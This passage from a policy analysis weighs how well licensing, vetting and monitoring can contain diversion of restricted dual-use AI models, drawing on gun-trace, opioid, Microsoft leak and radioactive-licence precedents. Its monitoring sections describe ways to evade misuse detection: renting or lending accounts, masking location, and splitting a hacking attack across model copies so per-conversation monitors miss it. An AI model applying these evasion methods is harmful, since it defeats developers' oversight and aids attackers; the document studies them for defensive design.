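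From July 1993, Virginia limited customers to one handgun from its dealers in any 30 days. Among guns traced in the Northeast, Virginia dealers had sold 35% of those bought before the limit and 16% of those bought afterwards. A limit on purchases can therefore reduce diversion from one place without removing any licence holders. The National Academies caution that traffickers may have moved to other states, and that the study behind these figures did not measure whether gun violence fell.

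More recently, some criminals have avoided licensed dealers by using privately assembled guns without serial numbers. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* that these made up 13% of the guns recovered in violent crimes in the state in 2021, up from almost none before 2015. Open-weight models offer AI users a similar way around licensing, at least for work those models can do.

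Comparisons between places also give mixed results. *Homicide and geographic access to gun dealers in the United States* found that having more dealers per person was associated with more gun homicide in major cities, but less in other cities and in suburbs. This reversal suggests that the number of dealers is not the main cause, though the study had no data on how many guns each dealer sold.

### One per cent of dealers, 57% of traces

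In 1998, ATF traced 55,990 guns to retail dealers who were still in business. About 1% of dealers accounted for more than half of these guns, and about 86% had none traced to them.

| Traced guns per dealer in 1998 | Number of dealers | Share of dealers | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 11,947 | 14.3% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 1,020 | 1.2% | 57.4% |
| 25 or more | 332 | 0.4% | 39.6% |
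| 50 or more | 132 | 0.2% | 27.2% |

Bad luck can't explain this, because dealers averaged about 0.7 traces each, and if they had all faced the same risk, probably none of the 83,272 would have had ten. But some dealers sell far more guns than others, so their risks differ. If 1% of guns end up in a crime, a dealer who sells 5,000 will average 50 crime guns, while one who sells ten will probably have none, even if both are equally careful.

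Gun sales are very concentrated. The National Academies cite a California study in which the 13% of dealers with more than 100 sales between 1996 and 1998 made 88% of all sales. Some dealers had many more traces than others of similar size, but the study did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

Laqueur and colleagues used later California records to correct for sales. Before the correction, 10% of dealers had sold 95% of the crime guns, but after it, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25%. That is still about twice what an even spread would give them, but a much weaker concentration than ATF's figure implies. Among the 10% of dealers who sold the most crime guns, an average of 2.4% of the guns they sold later turned up in a crime.

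Some dealers seem to be persistently riskier than others. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* tracked guns sold in California from 1996 to 2021. After adjusting for sales volume and other differences between dealers, it found that a handgun was more likely to become a crime gun if a larger share of the dealer's sales in the previous year had become crime guns. If the differences between dealers were only chance, one year's results would not help predict the next year's.

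A persistently risky dealer may be honest but have a shop in a violent area, or customers who buy for someone else. Dealers who break the law on purpose are a smaller group, but each can do much more damage. Between July 1996 and December 1998, ATF investigated trafficking in more than 84,000 guns. A National Academies table lists 114 investigations in which a licensed dealer was trafficking, about 8% of the investigations with a known number of guns. These 114 cases involved 40,365 guns, or nearly half the total. (The accompanying text gives the share as more than half, which doesn't match the table.) The median dealer case involved 42 guns and the average 354, so a few large cases account for much of the dealer total.

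In 2000, ATF inspected 1,012 dealers who had not cooperated with traces or had at least ten traced guns. It found violations at about three-quarters of them, although more than half had only record-keeping violations. When the inspections ended, 202 of the dealers could not account for 13,271 guns. ATF had picked these dealers because they looked risky, so the results are weak evidence about dealers in general. But they suggest that past traces can help inspectors find dealers whose guns go missing.

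### What traces miss

A trace normally stops at the first retail buyer. Suppose a shop lawfully sells a pistol in 1990, the buyer resells it privately, and in 1998 a burglar steals it from the second owner and uses it in a robbery. ATF would trace the pistol to the shop, which did nothing wrong. If the second owner had instead sold the pistol to another dealer, who sold it to a criminal without recording the sale, the trace would still lead to the first shop and would not identify the dealer who diverted the pistol. More than half of ATF's trafficking investigations involved second-hand guns.

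Many traces fail before that point. Criminals file off serial numbers, police submit incomplete details, and some dealers keep poor records or don't reply. According to ATF, about 60% of requests led to the first dealer and only 40% to the first buyer. ATF also found no compliance problems at some dealers that had many traces and sold 6,000 to 15,000 guns a year.

Changes in police practice make trends even harder to interpret. Police sent ATF about 55,000 trace requests in 1993 and more than 200,000 in 1999, mainly because ATF encouraged them to trace more guns. The number of licences fell by more than half over the same period. The resulting rise in traces per licence is not evidence that the remaining dealers became many times more dangerous. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* warns that traced guns are not a random sample and may not represent the guns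 criminals use. Where police trace every gun they recover, ATF considers the results representative of that area.

### How much was due to oversight?

Two later changes suggest that oversight affected diversion more than the number of dealers did. One was at Badger Guns & Ammo, a shop near Milwaukee already notorious for selling to criminals. Live Science's *With Weaker Laws, More Guns Are Being Trafficked to Criminals* reports that the number of guns linked to both the shop and a later crime rose by 203% after Congress adopted the Tiahrt amendments, which reduced the pressure on dealers to keep guns from criminals. The Johns Hopkins University researchers blamed the change in policy. The increase was at a single shop, so growth in the number of licences elsewhere can't explain it. But the shop was unusually bad, and the effect on an ordinary dealer may have been much smaller.

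The other change is in who traffics guns. In ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*, licensed dealers were the traffickers in 1.6% of investigations from 2017 to 2021, compared with almost 9% in the study from the 1990s. ATF suggests that better screening, regulation or business practices might be responsible. The number of these cases also fell, from about 46 a year to 27, even though the later study covered far more investigations, so the smaller share isn't only a result of ATF investigating more of other kinds of trafficking. The two studies used different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The cut in licences probably doesn't explain most of it, because the number of licences had already dropped steeply by the end of the earlier study.

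Unlicensed private sellers and straw purchasers, who buy guns for someone else, each featured in about 40% of the later investigations. Thefts from dealers featured in 17%. Better control of dishonest dealers left many other ways to divert guns, including some that go through honest dealers.

Laqueur and colleagues found a similar improvement in California. In 2010, a quarter of dealers accounted for half of the crime guns that police recovered within a year of sale. By 2019, a quarter of dealers accounted for 35%. State officials told the researchers that their efforts to shut down bad dealers might explain the change. That is plausible, but the officials were judging their own work. The total number of crime guns rose over the same period, along with gun sales, so having fewer bad dealers did not mean fewer guns reached criminals.

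### Buprenorphine: more prescribers, few extra patients

Buprenorphine is an opioid that doctors use to treat addiction to stronger opioids. Patients sometimes sell it or give it away. *Buprenorphine Use for Analgesia in Palliative Care* describes the X-waiver, which US clinicians for years needed from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe the drug for addiction. Physicians needed eight hours of training, and advanced practice clinicians needed 24. A law signed on 29 December 2022 removed the waiver requirement, so a clinician with an ordinary DEA registration for drugs of this class could prescribe buprenorphine wherever state law allowed it. By federal estimates, this increased the number of eligible prescribers more than tenfold.

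The waiver also limited how many patients each prescriber could treat. According to *At a Crossroads*, a 2006 amendment let prescribers move from 30 patients in the first year to 100 afterwards, and a 2016 rule raised the maximum to 275. The government could therefore expand treatment by admitting more prescribers or by letting each one treat more people. The 2022 law removed both the waiver requirement and the patient limit, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

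Prescribing changed much less than eligibility. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* compared trends before and after the waiver requirement ended. Prescriptions by emergency physicians had been falling by about 18 a month. Afterwards the decline was no longer statistically significant, but prescriptions did not increase. The study used the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the new law, so anything else that changed at about the same time could affect the result. In national pharmacy data, the number of clinicians prescribing buprenorphine rose, but the number of patients changed little.

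An earlier relaxation had a similar result. In April 2021, the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians treating no more than 30 patients. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* covers communities in four states until May 2022. In Massachusetts, 66 more people (1.7%) were receiving buprenorphine than expected from the earlier trend. Communities in Kentucky, New York and Ohio had no increase over their expected totals.

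One reason is that clinicians faced obstacles other than permission. *The potential impact of clinical decision support* notes that even those with waivers had prescribed less buprenorphine than they could. A newly eligible doctor may have no experience with addiction or may not want to treat it, and if she never prescribes buprenorphine, she adds none to the supply that patients could sell.

The end of the waiver is therefore a poor test of whether diversion rises with the number of active licence holders. Prescription records don't show what patients do with their pills either. A federal study of death records gives some indirect evidence, but it covers July 2019 to June 2021, before the waiver ended. It found buprenorphine in 2.6% of opioid overdose deaths, usually alongside other drugs, and the share did not grow after the government made remote prescribing easier in 2020.

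### Take-home methadone

Methadone, another opioid for treating addiction, is a better test of what happens when each authorised person gets more. American clinics normally require patients to take many doses under supervision. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, federal regulators allowed clinics to give stable patients up to 28 days of take-home doses, and less stable patients up to 14. A patient with four weeks of methadone at home has far more to sell, lose or leave within a child's reach.

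Federal health researchers compared monthly overdose deaths before and after the change. Deaths involving methadone and other overdose deaths both jumped in March 2020. Methadone deaths then levelled off, while other overdose deaths kept rising. Methadone's share of all overdose deaths fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2021.

The falling share is weak evidence by itself, because illegal fentanyl was killing more people and would have reduced methadone's share anyway. The levelling off is more informative, because a large increase in diverted methadone would probably have caused more deaths. A typical patient's dose can kill someone who isn't used to opioids. But the pandemic changed many other things, and death records don't show whether people took their own methadone or someone else's. A smaller or less deadly increase in diversion could have gone unnoticed. Clinics still decided which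 patients could take doses home, and their judgment may have kept the risk down.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The closest precedent for restricted cyber models is the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008. Microsoft gives approved security firms details of flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fix to the public, so that they can update their own products to block attacks. Some firms have also received proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to trigger a flaw. This code helps defenders test their protection, but attackers can also use it as a starting point for an attack.

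In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Within days, code that could crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written and submitted with his report. Microsoft said the code appeared to match information it had shared with its partners. In May, it said a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled the firm.

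This was a single case of diversion, by one licensee out of dozens, and it can't show how quickly the risk grows with the number of partners. The confidentiality agreement did not prevent the leak, but it gave Microsoft clear grounds for expelling DPTech. The leaked file also contained something its author could recognise, which gave investigators an unusual advantage. If DPTech had passed on only a description of the flaw, investigators would have found it much harder to show where an attacker had got the idea.

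The suspected leak in 2025, which concerned flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software SharePoint, was harder to trace. A researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and Microsoft released fixes on 8 July. Microsoft later found that attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since 7 July. The attackers, whom Microsoft linked to China, later broke into hundreds of systems. Dustin Childs, whose team at the security company Trend Micro ran the contest, said that partners had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation.

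The attacks began the day before the fix came out, so the attackers can't have learned of the flaws by studying the fix, as attackers often do. This timing supports Childs's theory but doesn't prove it. Somebody could have found the flaws independently, especially since the contest had shown that an attack was possible, or someone outside the programme who had handled the report could have leaked the information. Unlike in 2012, no recognisable code publicly tied the attack to a partner.

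Microsoft changed the programme anyway. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that companies in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. They would instead get a more general written description at the same time as the fix. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, so even an honest Chinese partner could come under pressure to share what it knew. Anthropic listed a similar risk, that someone could compel access to its models.

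The restriction reduced what each leak could reveal, and Microsoft didn't need to know which partner was responsible. But it left some honest firms able to protect their customers only after everyone else had the fix. Because the restriction depended on a firm's country, it would not limit what a dishonest employee at an American partner could leak.

### What differs for AI

A gun dealer can divert only the guns it can obtain, and a patient only the pills the clinic supplies, but a licensed user of an AI model can serve strangers through a relay and still have full use of the model. One bad licensee could therefore account for an even larger share of diversion than one bad gun dealer, and the number of licences would be an even poorer guide to total diversion. A developer can limit how much each licensee can divert by capping each account's use. Virginia's handgun limit and the old limits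 on buprenorphine patients worked on the same principle.

Developers can also keep better records than ATF. Police can trace a gun only after recovering it, whereas a developer can log every request, including those that never lead to a crime. The developer can also adjust for volume from the start. If 100 of a bank's million requests look suspicious, and 50 of a consultancy's 1,000 do, the bank has more warnings but the consultancy's rate is 500 times as high. Ranking customers by number of warnings would ignore volume, as the most quoted gun figure does.

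But just as ATF usually can't trace a gun past its first buyer, a developer may not be able to use its logs to trace diversion past the licensed account.

Developers have the greatest advantage once they find a bad licensee, because they can cut off an account remotely within minutes. A gun remains usable long after ATF closes the shop that sold it. Laqueur and colleagues found that among handguns California police recovered in violent crimes, the median time since the last recorded sale fell from 15 years in 2010 to four years in 2021, so closing a shop can still take years to have its effect. Cutting off an account doesn't disable exploits its users already have, however, and DPTech's leaked code kept working after Microsoft expelled the firm.

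## Can vetting hold up as applicants multiply?

If applications grow tenfold and vetting stays equally accurate, it will make about ten times as many mistakes, both accepting bad applicants and rejecting good ones. Software can check any number of passports, but a reviewer has to spend time deciding whether someone has a good reason to use a restricted model. Quick checks are also easier to cheat. In an undercover test in 2007, US investigators applied for a radioactive material licence for a company that existed only on paper, and the agency issued a genuine one without ever visiting the company. They withdrew a second application, in another state, after the examiner said she would visit the office.

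### Four things to check

A developer may want to check that an applicant is a real person, belongs to the institution they name, has a legitimate purpose, and can keep the access secure. Someone can pass one check and fail another. A virologist with a university post could want to build a weapon, and one with a legitimate purpose could share her password with a student.

Identity checks are the easiest part of vetting to automate, because software can compare a photo ID with a live selfie in seconds. But these checks can't establish who will use the account afterwards. The journalist Francis Cheng found that in 2026 brokers were paying people small sums to open and verify AI accounts for strangers. In these cases the ID is genuine and the face matches it, so better forgery detection wouldn't help.

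Checking an applicant's affiliation can be partly automated. A reply to a message sent to a university address shows that the applicant can read mail there, but not that they work in a laboratory. For companies, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers ask customers who rent advanced chips to declare their line of business and what they plan to run, then compare the declaration with official records. According to the paper, shell companies could evade this check, and it is meant as one layer of enforcement, not the main safeguard against a determined adversary.

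Judging an applicant's purpose requires a person. Software can reject an empty or copied description of someone's work, but anyone can now use an AI model to write a convincing one. OpenAI has a staff member review every application for GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-science model. OpenAI's *Request access* form lists legitimate scientific research among the criteria, and no database records which research is legitimate.

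Some security checks are automatic. When an individual member of OpenAI's cyber programme registers a physical security key, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies. A login credential stored on a phone doesn't count. It is much harder to find out whether a laboratory locks its computers or closes the accounts of people who leave. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, which a person has to read about and assess.

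A developer could also reduce what users have to secure. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes trusted research environments, where approved researchers bring their code to sensitive data and only checked results can leave. If a developer offered a restricted model this way, a thief with a stolen login would have trouble getting anything out. But somebody would have to check the results, so the developer would do less vetting of users but more reviewing of their work.

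### NTI's four risk levels

One way to cope with many applicants is to keep the expensive checks for the most dangerous tools. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose this in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The framework covers specialised software that, for example, designs proteins or predicts how a virus will behave. Developers often let people download such tools, so the framework has separate rules for downloading a model and for using it on the developer's servers.

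| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it on a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many species' proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
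| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The level of requirements depends on how much the tool could help someone cause harm. Carter and Butchello would consider a higher level for tools that use new experimental data, produce designs unlike anything in nature, or work across many organisms. Hosting a tool relaxes the requirements by one level, because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

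Each group of users must pass the previous group's checks as well as new ones. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and must belong to an institution or group with an interest in biological tools. To show a reason for access, the user also needs stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID, and a link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer also reviews grant documents or the institution's oversight of the work, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. A computer could do most of the basic legitimacy check in seconds, but the project check might take a reviewer an afternoon.

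Companies that make DNA to order check their riskiest orders more strictly than this, often requiring signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for the software because it supplies only designs, not physical material.

Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach levels 3 and 4, which would limit the number of slow reviews. But the people they interviewed worried that developers at institutions with poor funding or high staff turnover might struggle to find the staff to maintain even the simple registration for level 2. Carter and Butchello therefore favour shared platforms that vet users for many developers. A platform for scientists with a common funder would already have information about who they are and what they are working on, but it would not have this for unfamiliar applicants.

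Growth also makes fairness harder to maintain. Publications and a well-known employer are quick to check, but they favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human rather than an automated system to evaluate the information. Human evaluation would help a good scientist with an unusual career, but it is also the hardest part of vetting to expand.

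### Matching credentials to answers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving users access to particular subjects instead of whole models. A classifier would sort each of the model's answers into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and users would receive the answer only if they held a verified credential for that category. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might an attacker who has split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces. Someone affiliated with a recognised research facility would get the answer, and others would learn what verification they needed. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

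He suggests starting with two tiers. Everyday questions would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, an outside company would check the user's work email and get confirmation from an authorised representative of their organisation. When the classifier was unsure, the model would continue with extra logging.

This could limit diversion, because a login stolen from a hospital's security team would unlock answers about cybersecurity but not virology. It could also reduce the number of applications, since most people would never need a credential. But it is still a concept. Wybitul would ideally build the classifier into the model as small modules, each trained only on one risky subject, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown this to work in large language models. He also leaves false alarms, privacy and unequal access as open problems.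 Even with a perfect classifier, a malicious virologist would pass, because the classifier would identify only the subject of the answer and the credential would show where the user worked, not what they intended.

The scheme needs agreed categories, and biologists have begun to write them. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 test questions in three groups. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them for general users because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe, though biosecurity specialists who had passed extra, in-depth vetting might get access. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses, and verified researchers could have the answers. Models should answer the remaining 144 for anyone. If developers adopted these groups, someone who borrowed an ordinary researcher's login would still not get the most dangerous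 material.

Verification itself is less developed. Marshall and colleagues note that little guidance exists on controlled access for verified researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, finds that cloud companies verify customers inconsistently and that no binding rules require anyone to verify users of AI models.

### 10,000 applicants, 50 of them bad

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them intend to misuse or resell the access. A check stops 90% of the bad applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. It lets in five bad applicants and refuses 199 good ones. At the same accuracy, ten times as many applicants would produce ten times as many of both mistakes:

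| Applicants | Bad applicants | Bad applicants admitted | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 199 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,990 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 5 | 1,999 |

The last row assumes that the extra applicants are all honest, perhaps because every criminal who wanted access had already applied. The programme would then admit no more bad users than before, but still turn away ten times as many good ones. These figures are invented, and developers don't appear to have published their real error rates.

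In the first two rows, about one admitted user in 2,000 is bad, so the average user is no riskier after the expansion, but the number of bad users rises from five to 50. To keep it at five, the developer would have to stop 99% of bad applicants instead of 90%, and a stricter check would probably refuse more good applicants too.

Most refusals are mistakes, even with this fairly accurate check. In the first row, it refuses 244 people, of whom 199 (82%) are good. The developer therefore can't treat a refusal as strong evidence of bad intent and has good reason to hear appeals. If every refused applicant appealed and each appeal took an hour, reviewers would need 244 hours for 10,000 applicants and 2,440 hours for 100,000, which is more than a year's work for one person.

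Letting applicants try again is cheaper but riskier. If attempts were independent, a bad applicant with three attempts would have a 27% chance of getting in, and about 14 of the 50 would get in instead of five. Nearly every good applicant would get in too. In practice the attempts probably aren't independent. If the software can't read a certain country's passports, an honest holder will fail every time, and only a human reviewer can help.

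### Fictitious companies and radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested whether vetting can stop a made-up company from obtaining radioactive material. Many businesses legitimately use small radioactive sources, for example in moisture gauges on building sites, but someone who collected enough of them could make a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues some of the licences for these sources, and states that have agreements with it issue the rest.

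In the first test, described in *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), GAO registered two companies under fictitious names and sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to a state. An NRC examiner phoned nine days later and asked for corrections, including a promise to return the machines to the company's office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise and received a licence about four weeks after applying. The NRC had given its examiners 12 screening criteria, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them if they saw nothing suspicious.

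The investigators then altered the licence to remove its quantity limit and sent copies to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as requested, with a volume discount. One supplier said it didn't check licences with the NRC. The state's examiner, by contrast, said she would inspect the office and storage facilities before granting a licence, as the state had long required, and GAO withdrew its application.

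The NRC later told its own offices and the states to visit unknown applicants. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a new test with three fictitious companies, each in leased premises that investigators left empty. Officials refused two of them because of what they learned on the visits. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key parts of the business, and granted the licence. GAO then got sellers to commit to selling it several batches of material that together reached a more dangerous category. Visits screen applicants much better than forms do, but only if the visiting officials are willing to doubt what they hear.

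Five applications are too few to give a failure rate, but they show two weaknesses, one in deciding who gets a licence and one in confirming that a licence is real. The NRC has done more about the first. Since 2019, its guidance has required in-person visits to all unknown applicants. As of March 2026, it did not require sellers of the smaller dangerous quantities to confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators used shell companies and fraudulent licences to buy radioactive material from two American vendors.

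An AI developer that hosts its own model can avoid the forged-licence problem by looking up each account in its own records. The problem could return if an intermediary, such as a security vendor, admitted customers who showed it an approval letter from the developer. The intermediary would need to confirm each letter with the developer, as the radioactive-source suppliers should have done with licences.

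Developers have a harder time dealing with fictitious companies because they can't visit thousands of offices around the world. In 2020, GAO began setting up the shell companies for its later test, complete with websites, and NRC staff didn't learn of the operation until March 2022. An equally patient applicant could meet Anthropic's one-year registration requirement for small testing firms, though waiting wouldn't satisfy its other conditions. Developers could use GAO's approach to test their own vetting, by hiring people to apply under false pretences and counting how many got in.

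### OpenAI's August 2026 lockout

Around 19 August 2026, some people OpenAI had approved for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its cyber programme, lost access to it. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that they had used it for more than a month, and another for only a day. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", and emailed those users a link to verify again.

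This made things worse for several people in the thread. The system found them ineligible, although they had passed before. At least two reported that they could no longer start the process after three failed attempts. Support staff confirmed to one user that the technical issue had caused the loss of their earlier approval, but said they could not restore it or change the new result.

OpenAI has since said it fixed a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error but did not promise to restore anyone's access. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

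Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people lost access wrongly. A complaints thread overrepresents people who had problems, and some of the later refusals may have been correct, because the original fault may have approved applicants who should have failed. Users could not tell whether their own refusals were correct, because OpenAI gave no reasons. One argument for this secrecy is that impostors could use a detailed explanation to fix their applications. Wybitul, by contrast, would publish the requirements so that people can get the right credentials in advance.

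The people locked out could still use OpenAI's ordinary models, with the usual safeguards. Those safeguards could cause refusals and delays for someone in the middle of a security job. Some may turn to an open-weight model or a reseller, so wrongly locking people out could add to the demand for diverted access.

### Central vetting or trusted institutions?

A developer that vets everyone itself can apply the same rules to all applicants and notice when 20 of them use the same phone number. But it knows little about most of them, and every application adds to its queue. In April, when OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals, it expected onboarding to take time, according to Axios. A fault in a central system can also affect users everywhere at once, as the lockout did.

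*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their affiliated scientists and take responsibility for vetting them, under a system modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. A university already knows whom it employs, and a head of department can usually tell whether a project is real. If 1,000 institutions each vouched for ten people, the developer would have to vet 1,000 institutions instead of 10,000 individuals.

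But a careless institution could let in everyone it vouched for, and a dishonest applicant could look for the most careless one. Institutions also want their staff to have the best tools, which gives them a reason to approve people. Independent researchers have nobody to vouch for them. *Know Your Scientist* combines vouching with screening of the model's output and monitoring of users' behaviour.

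In GAO's first test, the NRC issued the licence without a visit, which the state would not have done. The state did better because its rule was stricter, and the NRC could have adopted the same rule, so the result does not favour delegation. Delegation works well only if someone makes sure that every institution does the checks properly.

Vetting also depends on whom applicants trust. Carter and Butchello heard that some foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government, and that others might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A university or an international research funder might be able to vet people who would refuse to give their details to a government.

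### Nationality rules

A nationality rule is far easier to apply than any judgement about purpose because it requires only a passport. It also fits existing US export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a developer has to collect users' nationalities first. When the US government briefly required a licence for foreigners to use two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

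Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for screening people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. It covers AI companies' staff, not their customers, but the choice is similar. Under a US arms-export rule, nationality alone does not bar someone from receiving technical data. The company can screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. Unlike a passport check, this can clear a Chinese-born engineer who has no such ties and catch an American who does.

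A nationality rule could exclude many leading AI researchers. As of July 2023, about 70% of those based in the US were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The rule also would not stop paid stand-ins, who can come from any country the developer accepts.

Reviewing someone's contacts takes time and intrudes on their privacy. In California, an employer that hires an outside investigator to vet staff must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the person request a copy of the report. A counter-espionage specialist told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security proposes limiting the burden by matching the review to the person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists, while the few who could copy a model's parameters or disable its safeguards would face the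 most rigorous review. A developer could investigate a small group of licensed users in the same way, but it could hardly do so for 10,000 freelancers.

### Checking again

An approval becomes less reliable over time because people change jobs, companies change owners, and an honest user may run short of money. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies recheck their own staff periodically and whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly. Similar checks on licensed users could find a contractor who left a firm months ago but still has access.

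Vetting users again at renewal repeats its errors as well as its benefits. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the programme admitted 9,751 good users. If an annual check wrongly refused 2% of them, about 195 would lose access in the first year. After five checks, nearly 10% of these users would have lost access at least once, assuming independent errors. Repeating the check would also do little to remove the five bad users, who had already found a way to pass it.

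Renewing a license is more useful if the developer checks something new, such as whether the user still works for the firm that vouched for them. The developer could spare most users repeat checks by vetting again only after a change of employer, a change of ownership or a move to a tier with fewer safeguards. But it would then rely on users to report such changes, and someone who has sold their account is unlikely to do so.

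## Can monitoring keep pace once users are admitted?

Once users have access, a developer has to find diversion by monitoring. Software can scan every request whether a programme has 200 users or 100,000. Deciding which alarms matter is harder, because a stranger on a licensed account may send the same requests as the security tester who owns it. People still have to do some of that work, and it grows with the number of users. Developers can reduce their share by passing alarms to their customers, and can limit how much a diverted login is worth.

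### What a developer can see

Suppose Ana works for a licensed firm in Lisbon and tests its clients' networks with a restricted model. The model's developer can see what she asks and how the model answers, unless it has agreed not to keep that text. It can also see when she signs in, what kind of login she uses, and her device and internet address. Over several weeks, it can learn what is normal for her account, such as how many requests she sends a day and which programming languages she uses.

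If the account then signs in from a new laptop in another country and starts sending requests in Russian, somebody else may be using it, or Ana may be travelling or have a new client. A careful thief can hide most of these clues by routing traffic through an address in Lisbon and working Portuguese office hours. If Ana is renting out her access, she can run the stranger's requests from her own laptop, and the sign-in data will look normal.

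Request volume identifies only the heaviest users. Judging by figures from Anthropic, Alibaba sent about 850 requests a day through each of its fraudulent accounts at the peak of its campaign to copy Claude. That is a lot for one person typing, but not for a programmer running several AI agents. Xiaomi averaged about 13 requests a day per account. Anthropic therefore also searches metadata for links between accounts, and tries to trace a whole group to one organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. This works on a pool of thousands of fake accounts, but a genuine account that a licensed user lends to a friend may have no links to any other account.

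### Why diversion is harder to spot than misuse

A developer can find misuse by comparing requests with its rules. If someone asks for help encrypting a hospital's files for ransom, it hardly matters whose account the request came from. Diversion is harder to detect this way because it depends on who is using the account, and the text of a request may give no clue about that.

Licensed security work makes monitoring even harder. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, these questions could be preparation for an attack. But Ana would ask both in an ordinary week, because clients pay her to break into their systems unnoticed.

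*Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over many sessions, argues that developers should look less at a user's apparent intent and more at what the user has gradually got the model to produce. A growing collection of working exploits would be alarming on a public account, but professional testers build one up as part of their job. This approach would therefore probably flag many honest users in the least restricted tiers.

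The main difference between Ana and an intruder is that the owner of the target has agreed to her test. A developer could ask firms to register each client's internet addresses before a job starts, and raise an alarm if the model works on anything else. That would catch a stranger who used Ana's login against an unregistered hospital. However, some clients would not want an AI company to know which of their systems worried them, and a malware analyst may have no client address to register.

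### An attack split across many accounts

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted that nobody had published an evaluation of the in-house monitors at companies such as Anthropic. Academic researchers have instead built their own monitors. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested whether a monitor that compares accounts can find attacks that look harmless within any single account.

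The researchers first built such an attack, in which a weaker open-weight model made the plan and gave small jobs to copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, without giving them the larger plan. In one hacking exercise, the jobs included listing the files in a folder and searching a recording of network traffic for readable text. The weaker model solved none of the hard exercises alone, but 37–40% of them with this help. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about a fifth of the attacks. An outsider with a diverted login could use the same method, and would need to send the restricted model only the parts that an open-weight model couldn't do.

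The new monitor scores how suspicious each request is, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. The language model is slow and expensive, but about 99% of traffic never reaches it.

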